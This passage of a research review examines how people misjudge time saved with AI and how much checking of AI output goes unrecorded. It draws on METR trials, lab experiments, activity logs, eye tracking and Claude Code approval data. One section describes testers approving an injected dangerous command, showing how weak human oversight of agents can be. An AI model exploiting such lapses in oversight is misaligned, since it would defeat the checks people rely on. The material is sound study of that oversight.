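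A task like that is a 90% saving, and leaving it out lowers the average. METR (2026) therefore thinks the true savings were probably larger than measured, and that developers were probably getting more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

The time records, which had been reliable in the first trial, also had problems. By late 2025 many developers were using coding agents and doing something else while they waited, and some told METR they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

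A developer might give an agent a task, spend 40 minutes on other work and then spend 10 minutes checking the result. The time spent on the task could be counted as either 10 minutes or 50. If the other work was a second task in the trial, and the developer logs 50 minutes for the first task and 40 for the second, the log totals 90 minutes when only 50 have passed. Any glances at the agent's progress along the way were also checking, but they probably won't appear in the log. Software logs have a similar problem.

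This weakens the first trial's most reassuring result, that people could keep good records of their minutes when they worked on one thing at a time with an AI that answered quickly. There is much less reason to think they can do so while supervising several agents. For the same reason, the second trial can't show whether the 39-point gap has shrunk.

### What technical workers said in 2026

When the trial ran into problems, METR also used a survey. *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity*, published in May 2026, reports responses collected between February and April from 349 people, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders.

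The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, equivalent to tasks taking 67% less time. METR also asked respondents, in three different ways, how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

Gains in speed and value can differ because people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have done. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart in one hour, when building it by hand would have taken 12. The work is 12 times faster, but if the researcher would never have spent 12 hours on it, the chart may be worth very little. For this reason, METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift*, also from May 2026, separates the gain on old tasks, the gain on new tasks and the gain in value.

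METR gives several reasons to doubt the answers, most importantly its own first trial, where developers overestimated the time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points. Subtracting 40 points from the 67% would leave a saving of 27%, which means working about 1.4 times as fast as without AI. This is only an illustration, because nobody knows whether the error is the same size with better tools and different people.

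METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR weakly favours the explanation that its staff knew about the earlier trial and were more careful. They may also have overcorrected, or AI may help less with the work they do.

The researchers then looked closely at seven people who had claimed gains of at least ten times on two or more of the value questions. They could see the finished work of two of them, and were confident that both had overstated the gain. They were suspicious of two more. A fifth person did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR suspected that the gain was in speed or quantity rather than value. There was too little information to judge the other two.

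The sample is also a weakness, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those keen on AI may have been more likely to do so. Despite these doubts, METR considers the average gains in value plausible, but it questions whether people would give the same answers after more thought.

Looking back to March 2025, respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable as it would have been without it. That month falls within the period of METR's first trial, in which developers took longer with AI. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the trial timed different people doing different work and measured speed rather than value. But the developers in the trial wrongly believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time, which would have made them 1.25 times as fast, close to the respondents' estimate of 1.3.

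The survey included questions about how people review AI work, but METR had not analysed the answers when it published the results.

### Measurements since then

METR has since tried two other approaches. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up research inside the company. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's researchers used performance data, staff surveys and about 15 interviews, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice the previous pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis.

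This method measures how quickly the models improve, so it doesn't rely on people's estimates of how much time they saved. It also doesn't measure how many hours staff spend checking AI-generated work. Outsiders can't examine much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

The other approach is a small experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on November 30, 2026. METR gave every participant the same task, speeding up a program that trains an AI model, and randomly assigned each of them either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, both Anthropic models. Each person had eight hours of active working time. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

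This design avoids both of the problems that spoiled the second trial. Everyone has the same task, so nobody can hold one back, and nobody has to give up AI. It counts only active human time, which excludes the minutes when an agent is working alone. But no group works by hand, so the 1.8 measures how much more people got done with one model than with another, not how much time either model saves.

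## Why do people misjudge how long AI-assisted work takes?

METR's trial couldn't show whether its developers had misjudged how long their tasks took with AI or how long the same tasks would have taken without it. Two experiments published in 2026 measured these errors separately for short, simple tasks. People predicted the time without AI almost correctly but badly underestimated the time with AI. Because these were forecasts, the experiments don't show how accurately people remember the time afterwards.

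### Predictions and a hidden timer

In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 401 American adults to read descriptions of small tasks and predict how long they would need, with and without AI. Another 836 did the tasks, alone or with a chatbot running GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, while a hidden timer ran. The 24 tasks included naming an Olympic medalist, finding a spelling error and summarizing an article. People using AI took 57.8 seconds longer than the first group had predicted. For people working alone, the difference was only 2.5 seconds, which could easily be chance.

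Mostly the same researchers then ran the three studies in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, with 2,691 participants. They preregistered both projects, recording their plans before collecting data, which makes it harder to select favorable results later. One study repeated the earlier design with 600 people predicting and 1,001 doing the tasks. It also compared predicted with actual effort, which people rated on a seven-point scale.

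| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 99 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Time with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Effort alone | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| Effort with AI | 1.76 | 1.74 |
| Effort saved | 0.90 | 0.62 |

People expected AI to save 56% of their time (55.7 ÷ 99), but it saved only 8% (7.5 ÷ 93.7), and even that may be due to chance. On the easy versions of the tasks, people took ten seconds longer with AI.

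The averages combine tasks with very different results. AI saved 89 seconds on writing a five-sentence product review but added 35 seconds to naming the colour that white and black make. People were right that AI can save time, but they also expected it to save time on tasks where typing the question took longer than answering it.

The researchers compared group averages rather than each person's forecast with that person's own time, so the results show that the average forecast was wrong but not how badly any one person misjudged their own work.

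### Prompting took longer than people expected for the whole task

Neither project measured checking time separately. The researchers divided the time spent with AI into writing the prompt, waiting for the reply and everything after it. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, writing the prompt took 48.7 seconds and everything after the reply took 37.6 seconds. Waiting took under three seconds in the earlier experiment.

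Those 37.6 seconds cover reading the reply, checking it, editing it and entering an answer, so the time spent on checking alone is unknown. The prompting figure may also include a little checking, because Yu and colleagues counted everything up to the last prompt as prompting, including time spent reading one reply before asking a follow-up question. This probably matters little, since most conversations had only one prompt.

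Still, forgetting to allow for checking cannot fully explain these low forecasts. People predicted 43.3 seconds for the entire task, but prompting alone took 48.7 seconds, so their forecasts would have been too low even if nobody had read the reply.

The error also varied between kinds of task in a way that suggests prompting contributes to it. People underestimated their time with AI most, by 65 seconds, on a group of tasks that included summaries, cooking instructions and a moral dilemma. In the earlier experiment, prompting for these tasks took 33 seconds longer than everything people did after the AI replied.

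The pattern was reversed for a logic puzzle. GPT-4o tended to answer it at length and in formal notation, and people spent 114 seconds longer on the reply than on the prompt. They had expected AI to save them more than two minutes, but they took nearly two minutes longer with it. One participant told the chatbot its answer was "getting a bit abstruse" and asked for simpler terms. Of the 24 tasks, this one is probably the closest to checking difficult professional work, where the reader has to follow an unfamiliar argument before judging it.

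### Less effort can feel like less time

In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, AI made the tasks feel easier, lowering average felt effort by 0.61 points, but made no significant difference to the average time they took. The correlation between felt effort and time was only 0.26, so differences in one account for about 7% of the variation in the other (0.26²). For example, copying a question into a chat box takes time but hardly any thought.

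Yu and colleagues suggest that people confuse saving effort with saving time, because easy work doesn't feel long. They draw on older research into time perception, including a 1994 study by Liu and Wickens, which found that mental demands affect people's estimates of time. The explanation is plausible, but neither project tested it directly. Testing it that way would require making AI-assisted work easier without making it quicker, then asking people how long it took.

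Some indirect evidence supports this theory. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, half of the forecasters predicted effort before time, and the other half predicted time first. Those who predicted effort first expected solo work to take 9.4 seconds longer than the others did, but the two groups' forecasts for work with help barely differed. Thinking about effort may therefore make solo work seem slower. The difference is about a sixth of the 55.7-second saving people expected, and it could be due to chance because it was one of several comparisons. People who dislike thinking hard also expected help to save more time, which fits the theory.

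Other results fit less well with the idea that people simply convert effort into time. People overestimated the effort of working alone but were nearly right about the time, whereas with AI they misjudged only the time. If they were converting one into the other, both errors should appear in the same condition.

The results for copying and pasting are also inconsistent. In the first experiment, people who pasted the instructions straight into the chatbot reported less effort but saved no significant time. In the later experiment, those who pasted saved 36 seconds but reported no significant drop in effort.

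How hard a task feels may not even be a good guide to how much mental effort it takes. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White, Rose and colleagues (2026) had 20 students read short Java programs with and without Google's Gemini chatbot. Every few seconds, a small motor on the student's arm or shoulder vibrated, and the student pressed a button. Slower presses suggest that the main task is taking up more attention. The students responded 11.2% more slowly when they had AI, but their ratings of workload and difficulty did not change significantly. They were still 6.9% slower during the quiz that followed, which they took without the chatbot.

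Some of that extra load probably came from checking. Several students said they compared the AI's explanation with their own reading when the code was complicated and accepted it when the code was simple. The ratings showed no difference, but this is weaker evidence than the slower presses. The researchers had about 8,000 button presses and only six sets of ratings from each student, so they could have missed a modest change in felt effort. The students also gave their ratings after the quiz, which everyone took without AI. And because the experiment set minimum and maximum reading times, it can't show whether people mistake mental load for time spent.

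### People expect much less from a human helper

Some forecasters predicted how long the tasks would take with help from another participant, whom the researchers described as highly intelligent. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, forecasters expected a person's help to save 17.1 seconds and AI to save 68.5 seconds. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, the expected savings were 10.8 seconds with a person and 55.7 seconds with AI.

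Both projects conclude that the bias is specific to AI. The data don't fully support this, because nobody did the tasks with a human helper. If explaining a sum like 27 + 56 to someone takes longer than adding it up, the people who expected human help to save time were also too optimistic, though by less. Expecting more from AI isn't necessarily a mistake, since a chatbot that replies in three seconds should usually be faster than a person. The comparison does show that people don't expect large time savings from every kind of help.

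### Practice made the error worse

Using AI didn't improve people's time estimates in the experiments, and Yu and colleagues found no link between how often people used AI and the size of their error. These results suggest that unfamiliarity with AI doesn't explain the misjudgment.

The last study in *The efficiency-gain illusion* directly tested the effect of experience. It randomly assigned 592 people to groups, most of which first did two tasks either with AI or alone. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. Those who had started with AI chose it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. They also agreed less that working alone was faster, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale.

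This is the closest either project comes to asking people about work they have just finished. The effect is small, and people in both groups generally still agreed that working alone was faster on easy tasks. Those who started with AI may have been justifying their later choices. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that a little practice corrects the error. It is also evidence against the theory that people confuse effort with time, because starting with AI changed beliefs about time without measurably changing beliefs about effort.

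Two tasks in a single session provide very little experience. Someone who has used AI every day for a year has had far more chances to notice when it slows them down, but they can notice only if they know how long the work takes without it.

### How well people remember time

Survey answers about checking depend on memory, which plays little part in these experiments. The best-studied comparison of self-reported and software-logged time concerns phone and computer use. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of discrepancies* by Parry and colleagues combined 106 results from such comparisons and found that reported and logged use were only moderately correlated. Fewer than 10% of self-reports came within 5% of the logged time, according to a meta-analysis cited in *Stress and Mood Associations With Smartphone Use in University Students*.

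Self-reported times can be too high or too low. *Problematic Smartphone Usage in Singaporean University Students* cites a review in which similar proportions of studies found overreporting and underreporting. Particular groups can still err mostly in one direction. In *Systematic Bias in Self-Reported Social Media Use*, 319 students reported an average of 146 minutes a day on social media, while the logs showed 102.

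Ordinary users told Foxit that they spent 3 hours 50 minutes a week on checking. If office workers overstated their checking by as much as those students overstated their social media use, the actual time would be about 2 hours 40 minutes. This only illustrates how large the error could be, and people could just as well underreport their checking.

An average can be accurate even when many individual answers are wrong, as long as the errors cancel out. *Calibration of Self-Reported Time Spent Sitting, Standing and Walking among Office Workers* compared 98 people's answers with measurements of their movement. The group averages differed from the measurements by no more than about 2% of the working day, although individual answers were often far off. For computer use, *Validated assessment tools for screen media use* lists correlations between self-reports and direct measurements of 0.50, 0.51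 and 0.29. A correlation of 0.5 means that self-reports account for only about a quarter of the variation between people. A survey might therefore get the average amount of checking roughly right but fail to identify who checks the most.

Poor memory alone doesn't explain why people overestimate how much time AI saves. If they misremembered work with and without AI in the same way, much of the error would cancel out in the comparison. For memory to explain the overestimate, people would have to remember AI-assisted work in particular as shorter than it was, and none of these studies examined whether they do.

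### Checking has no obvious end

Karen Feigh, a Georgia Tech researcher who studies how people work with automated systems, offers a reason why checking should be especially hard to estimate. In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), an article for The Conversation, Feigh calls the time and mental energy people spend checking AI's work the "verification burden" and links the term to a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Information Systems.

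People writing a report usually know when it is finished, or at least good enough, but people checking one don't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what it would look like. Feigh compares this with airport security, where screeners miss unusual threats more often than common ones because they easily conclude that there is nothing to find. If people checking a report find nothing after 20 minutes, the report may be correct or they may have missed something. If they find an error, the report has to be corrected and checked again.

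Checking can also feel unproductive because a checker may spend an hour confirming that nothing was wrong, without seeing the pages add up as a writer does. Feigh adds that people may gradually become less vigilant when automation usually performs well.

*The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) uses "verification burden" in a similar way, to cover the workload, time and mental intensity of managing verification. It predicts a lighter burden in software, where automated tests do some of the checking. Tests also give people a point at which to stop checking, although code that passes can still be wrong in ways nobody thought to test.

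Feigh's account explains why people would struggle to forecast checking time, but not why they would underestimate it rather than overestimate it. Someone who doesn't know when a check will end could allow too much time as easily as too little. Explaining an underestimate requires a further assumption, for instance that people expect the AI to be right first time and plan for a quick read. Nobody has tested that by asking people to predict how long prompting, checking and correcting will each take and then timing them.

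The article's evidence for lost time is also weaker than it looks. Feigh writes that completion times in METR's trial rose "when a verification step was included", but the trial never added or removed a checking step. Feigh does acknowledge that the studies don't establish a universal verification "tax".

A little evidence suggests that AI changes when people check their work. In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), programmers working without AI checked their code often and briefly, while those with AI finished the earlier stages sooner and had more time left for verification and debugging. People's sense of how long solo work takes may therefore already include many small checks, whereas with AI, checking may become a separate stage that is easy to leave out of a forecast. This is a guess, but it would help explain why forecasts are so much more accurate for solo work.

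### From a minute in a chat window to a day at work

The laboratory tasks took people a minute or two and the stakes were low. Spending 49 seconds writing a prompt can wipe out the benefit of AI on a task that short, but it hardly matters on one that takes three hours by hand. Checking and rework can also take much longer in longer work. The experiments show that people can be badly wrong about AI, but the 48-point gap shouldn't be applied to office work or software development.

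People underestimated their time with AI on the harder versions of the tasks too, by 47 seconds compared with 39 seconds on the easy ones. But even the harder versions took under five minutes, so these results are weak evidence about longer work, such as writing a legal brief or making a large change to a program. In METR's trial, experienced developers made the same kind of mistake on tasks lasting an hour or more, which is better evidence that the problem extends to professional work.

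AI may not make professional work feel easier the way it did with the laboratory tasks. Developers in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) said AI reduced the effort of routine coding but also described moving from writing code to supervising it. Supervising can be the harder part for people responsible for the result. One practitioner interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) checks AI output line by line and said, "I have to work harder, I feel like, with AI."

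If people mistake effort for time, those who find AI-assisted work harder should be less likely to overestimate the time it saves. If they overestimate it as much as those who find the work easier, the cause must be something else, such as a general belief that AI is fast. METR's trial can't settle this, because its published comparison of estimated and measured times doesn't separate these two groups of developers.

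## What do activity logs record, and what do they miss?

Activity logs record when people click and type, but not when they check AI-generated work. Estimates of checking time therefore depend heavily on how the analyst treats gaps between recorded events, and can be too high or too low.

### From time stamps to minutes

To estimate working time from a log, an analyst lists the events, measures the gaps between them, decides which gaps are too long to count as work, and labels the rest by activity.

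Suppose a developer sends an instruction to a coding agent at 10:00 and the agent finishes at 10:06. The developer starts the tests at 10:18, the tests end at 10:20, and the developer accepts the change at 10:45. These five events leave gaps of 6, 12, 2 and 25 minutes. If the developer was checking the whole time after the agent finished, checking took 39 minutes. But the developer could have spent the 25-minute gap reading carefully or taking a break.

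The result depends on where the analyst sets the idle-time cut-off and whether they drop longer gaps entirely or count them up to that limit.

| Longest gap that counts as work | Checking, if longer gaps are dropped | Checking, if longer gaps are cut to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 14 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 39 minutes | 39 minutes |

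So estimates of checking time from the same log range from 2 to 39 minutes. All six estimates assume the developer ignored the agent while it was working. Following its progress would add at most six minutes.

### How Copilot users labelled the gaps

The people who did the work can best label the gaps in an activity log, if they do it soon enough. Mozannar and colleagues, at MIT and Microsoft Research, used this approach in their 2022 study of 21 programmers.

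Copilot's log recorded only when the tool showed a suggestion and when the programmer accepted it, rejected it or browsed the alternatives. Mozannar and colleagues split each session into segments at these events. Within minutes of finishing a task, the programmers labelled the segments, replaying each one as often as they liked. Tasks lasted about 20 minutes at most, partly so that the programmers could still remember what they had been thinking.

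The sessions averaged 12.2 minutes and produced 3,490 gaps in total, so each gap lasted between four and five seconds on average. There were no half-hour silences to classify as work or idle time.

However, each gap could have only one label. Programmers who checked a suggestion and then started typing new code before the next event were told to label the whole gap as writing, which makes checking look shorter than it was. Participants also couldn't identify some gaps, mostly because the video was unclear. The researchers left out these gaps, which made up 6.5% of session time.

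In a session of average length, checking suggestions would take about 2.7 minutes (22.4% of the time), checking plus editing about 4.2 minutes (34.3%), and all Copilot-related activity about 6.3 minutes (51.5%). The share spent on checking alone varied a lot between people, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, but all except one spent at least a tenth of their session on it.

The labels are still self-reports, but they are better than survey answers because each one describes a few seconds that the person has just rewatched. METR's labellers sorted other people's recordings, so they had to infer from the screen what the developer was thinking.

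### Checking that happens after acceptance

A simpler way to measure checking is to time how long a suggestion stays on screen before the programmer accepts it. This requires no labelling, but it misses any checking done after that. Copilot showed suggestions in grey text, often one line at a time, and some programmers accepted them just to see the code in colour or find out what the next line would be.

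Mozannar and colleagues corrected for this by adding the time programmers spent checking a suggestion after they had accepted it.

| | Before correction | After correction | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted first, checked later (mean) | 3.25 seconds | 15.21 seconds | 4.7 |
| Accepted first, checked later (median) | 1.99 seconds | 6.48 seconds | 3.3 |
| Checked before acceptance (mean) | 3.96 seconds | 7.03 seconds | 1.8 |

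Programmers who had checked a suggestion before accepting it still went back to it 19% of the time. Those who had put off checking started right after accepting the suggestion 53% of the time. In the remaining cases, they may have checked later or not at all. The mean checking time for deferred suggestions is much higher than the median because a few checks took very long.

Accepting a suggestion was also a poor sign that the programmer approved of it. Programmers later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted without checking properly, compared with 18% of those they had checked first. The researchers therefore recommend measuring how many accepted suggestions are still in the code after, say, ten minutes.

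These multipliers may not suit other logs, because the right multiplier depends on how often people defer checking. If programmers deferred checking on a fifth of accepted suggestions and checked the rest before accepting them, the average would rise from 3.8 to 8.7 seconds, a multiplier of 2.3. If they deferred checking on half, the multiplier would be 3.1. The multipliers also shouldn't be applied to the 22.4%, which already includes checking after acceptance.

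The results also depend on the tool and the tasks. The suggestions averaged about 70 characters, which a person can check in seconds. An agent that changes ten files gives people different reasons to defer checking, and far more to read when they return. The tasks were small and self-contained, and a 20-minute session can't capture checking that happens the next morning. Eleven of the 21 programmers had never used Copilot before. The factors of 4.7 and 1.8 are specific to Copilot as it was in August 2022, but the finding that time before acceptance can badly understate time spent checking still holds.

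### An open window is not attention

Logs can also overcount. If a person opens a document and then takes a phone call, the software may record several minutes of work.

Buck, Caesar and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment*, logged the activity of 13 climate scientists as they wrote a report on the stability of a major Atlantic current system. An assistant built on Google's Gemini drafted the text, and the scientists checked, corrected and expanded it over five weeks. The log shows 46 hours and 33 minutes of logged-in time. The timeout was 15 minutes, so a person could leave the window open for 14 minutes without being timed out.

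Buck and colleagues call the total an approximation that may underestimate idle time and miss work outside the tool, such as offline proofreading. Even small errors per person would change the total noticeably. If each of the 13 scientists left the window open for ten minutes on five occasions, the log would contain 650 idle minutes, or 23% of the total. If each spent an hour proofreading a printed copy, the log would be missing 13 hours, or 28% of the total.

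The two errors could cancel out, but that isn't a safe assumption. A shorter timeout would exclude some of the time spent on phone calls, but also some of the time spent reading. The log contains 1,151 actions, one for every 2.4 minutes of logged-in time, so long gaps can't have been typical. They could still account for much of the time, because one 14-minute gap adds about as much as six average ones.

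The total also doesn't separate checking from writing, discussion or searching for papers. It measures how long the scientists were logged in, and they may have spent more or less time than that on checking.

The scientists guessed that a comparable report would normally take 100 to 200 hours, or 2.1 to 4.3 times the logged total. Yet 31% of them said the assistant made the work more than ten times as fast, which would imply more than 465 hours without it. There was no comparison group, so any speed-up calculated from an approximate log and a guess would look more precise than it is.

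### What eye tracking adds

An eye tracker can show whether a person was looking at the code while the log recorded no activity. Researchers usually count a fixation when the eye rests on one place for more than 200 milliseconds, which is long enough to suggest that the person is processing what is there.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, combined eye tracking with a log of activity in the code editor. Their 28 participants, mostly students, had to find and fix errors in Java code that Copilot had written. The log recorded the time of every keystroke, scroll, file change and program run to the millisecond, but it did not directly record reading. Of the 11 behaviours they analysed, the researchers could identify three only from gaze: reading the instructions, the code and the comments.

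The gaze data showed participants often switching between code and comments. Most of the comments were the instructions Copilot had worked from, so participants were probably comparing its code with those instructions. This comparison is a central part of checking, but an ordinary log would record no activity during it, except perhaps some scrolling. The log captured testing better. Participants ran the program about 7.5 times per task and used debugging tools about 2.4 times.

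The researchers told half of the participants that the code came from Copilot. This group fixed 57.7% of the errors, compared with 44.6% in the other group, where 11 of the 14 hadn't realised that AI had written the code. The groups were small and the difference only just reached statistical significance. Still, it suggests that how well people check code depends partly on their beliefs about it, which logs don't record.

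Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) later tested that belief with professionals in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*. They asked 32 practitioners from 20 organisations to review four short Python files, in which some sections were labelled as generated by an AI tool. In fact, people had written all of the code before such tools were common. The same sections appeared with the label for some reviewers and without it for others, so any difference in reading came from the label.

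Reviewers looked at labelled code for longer, by about 5 seconds (33%) on a six-line section that normally took 15 seconds and by about 15 seconds (60%) on a more complex 25-line section. The difference was small for short, simple sections. These percentages measure gaze time on particular sections, not total review time.

Many reviewers also said they read the labelled code more thoroughly. Khojah and colleagues found no sign of this in the jumps between eye fixations, which were about the same length with and without the label. These jumps tend to be shorter when people read line by line. Twenty reviewers said the label hadn't changed how they reviewed, although even they tended to glance at the labelled parts.

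The researchers' conclusion that people spent more time without being more thorough may be too strong. A reviewer can move through the code in the same steps but think harder at each one, and jump length wouldn't show that. The files contained deliberate faults, but the researchers didn't score how many each reviewer found, so the study doesn't show whether the extra seconds helped.

Both experiments took place in a controlled room with an eye tracker attached to the screen, and people may read more carefully when they know someone is recording their eyes. Webcams could let researchers study ordinary work. *GAZEAIDE* (Albarazi, Zakharov and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype from the software company JetBrains that uses a webcam to estimate which lines of code a developer looks at and for how long. The prototype also covers conversations with an AI assistant, where developers now do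 much of their reading.

Albarazi and colleagues state that recorded visits to a line estimate exposure to it, not fixations or understanding. They haven't yet evaluated how accurately the system identifies lines during natural reading, and they report no results from participants. The recordings may also contain confidential code and information about a person's behaviour, which could make employees reluctant to accept being recorded.

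### Agents fill the log with their own work

Coding agents produce far more detailed logs than Copilot did in 2022. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes a session log that includes the person's instructions, the agent's reasoning and replies, and every tool it uses, with time stamps and results. Such a log can show to the second when the agent ran a test, but it shows much less about the person.

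*SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real agent sessions from open-source projects, contained 11.6 million events by September 2026. About 229,000 of them, or 2%, were instructions from users. An analyst who counted events would therefore mostly be measuring the agent's activity.

The sessions may not be typical either. Developers have to install the logging tool and save its records with their code, which *AgentLogs* (2026) says biases the sample towards successful outcomes. A session that someone abandons after an hour of unsuccessful checking is less likely to appear. *AgentLogs* avoids this bias by including failed sessions, but nearly all of its sessions come from GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, so they are weaker evidence about people who supervise an agent on their own computer.

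*Soei* (2026) examined 45 real agent sessions and found that tools that keep only a limited history lose the long sessions, which held half of the evidence. It also found that about a quarter of the interactions that changed code ended unverified. The true share may be lower, because a developer who read the changes in another program would leave no trace in the agent's log.

When activity logs leave out time spent checking AI output, they make AI look faster. METR used 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff to estimate how much time they saved with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An AI model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR divided that by the time the person had spent. The resulting ratios ranged from about 1.5 to 13.

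Both parts of that division are uncertain. According to Epoch AI, a research group that adapted the method, METR found the model's estimates to be within a factor of two to three of human ones. The measured time spent depends on the idle-time rule. If a task would take 120 minutes by hand and the log shows 10 minutes of human work, the person appears to be 12 times as fast. If the log missed another 10 minutes of silent reading, the person was actually 6 times as fast.

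Epoch AI had even less detailed data, because it used finished code changes instead of transcripts. It used the times when people saved versions of a change to infer which days they had worked on it, then spread the working hours evenly over those days. It says it has no record of the actual hours to test this against. The method may be good enough for estimating the size of a project, but it can't separate time spent checking from time spent on other work.

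### What an approval shows

Some agents ask for permission before they run a command, and the logged answers look like a direct record of human oversight. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests.

An approval rate is weak evidence of how carefully people read requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 10 of them are dangerous. A reviewer who refuses only those 10 approves 99% of the requests, and one who approves everything without looking approves 100%. An analyst can't tell the two apart without knowing which requests were dangerous.

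Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

This is strong evidence that people can approve requests without taking them in. The rate may differ in real work. The testers had less to lose because they weren't working on their own projects, but they knew that someone was evaluating them. Anthropic also had a reason to publicise the result, because it was replacing these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

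Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests. People probably read plans more closely, since a plan comes up less often and affects more of the work. But a rejection doesn't necessarily mean they found a mistake. They may prefer another approach or have changed their minds about what they want.

The time between a request for approval and the person's answer would be more informative, at least when it is short. Nobody can read a 40-line command in one second, so a very quick approval is good evidence that the person didn't check it at that point. A slow approval doesn't show whether they read the command, because they may have been doing something else, such as talking to a colleague.

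### What an interruption shows

Many people stop answering requests for approval altogether. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of those sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. The figures fit that explanation, but Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

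Most interruptions don't show that someone has found an error. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people stopped the agent to correct it or supply missing technical information in 32% of cases. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, people wanted to take the next step themselves, for example by testing the result by hand. In those cases, the interruption may mark the start of checking, and the log may never record the rest of it.

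An uninterrupted turn is even harder to interpret, because a person who watched closely and saw nothing wrong leaves the same record as someone who left the room. Even among experienced users, about 91% of turns ran without an interruption. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by early January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes. These times measure how long the agent ran, and the person may have been watching for all of that time or none of it.

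Anthropic also used Claude to judge whether a person was involved in actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. Claude found signs of human involvement in 73% of the actions, but this figure is an upper bound because Claude sometimes saw a person where there was none. But Anthropic can't see what happens to an agent's work outside its own systems, so a customer may review the results of an agent that appears to run alone.

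Approvals will probably become less useful as data. Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several plans have used the automated check by default, unless the user had chosen another setting, so logs will contain fewer human decisions. An analyst could easily mistake that for a fall in checking, even if people now spend that time reading the finished code instead.

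## Who pays when checking is passed to other people?

Even an accurate record of the AI user's time leaves out displaced checking, the checking done by other people. Suppose AI cuts a developer's time on a code change from 120 minutes to 60, but the colleague who reviews it needs 25 minutes instead of 10. A study that times only the developer would show a saving of 60 minutes, but the total saving is 45 because the review takes 15 minutes longer. If a second colleague also reviews the change and needs the same extra time, the total saving falls to 30 minutes.

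METR's first trial timed the developers but not their reviewers, so it couldn't measure how much checking time was passed to other people. If AI code were easier to review than human code, a study that timed only the user would understate the time saved.

### An order to double output

The most detailed record of what happens to reviewers comes from a mid-sized business-software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can inspect before someone merges it into the project. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026.

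The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. They don't seem to have split their work into smaller pull requests, because the median one grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

AI's share of the doubling is less certain. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by about 1.5 at April 2026 levels of use. The rest of the increase reached everyone at once in early 2026, so it may or may not have come from AI. Two stricter methods gave average gains after adoption of only 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero.

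The company's target counted merged pull requests, so it didn't measure how much work the extra output created for reviewers. Spending on AI tools per pull request rose more than tenfold in nine months, and He and colleagues call this spending a lower bound on the cost, partly because it leaves out reviewers' time.

### More approvals, few extra comments

The company's total pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. Automated review handled much of the extra reviewing. The share of pull requests with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%.

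Human reviews also became less detailed. He et al. separate reviews with a written comment from approvals without one. The table applies their percentages to the growth in pull requests, starting from 100 in early 2025.

| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
| Silent approval | 50 | 146 | 2.9 times |
| None | 11 | 99 | 9 times |
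| Total | 100 | 310 | 3.1 times |

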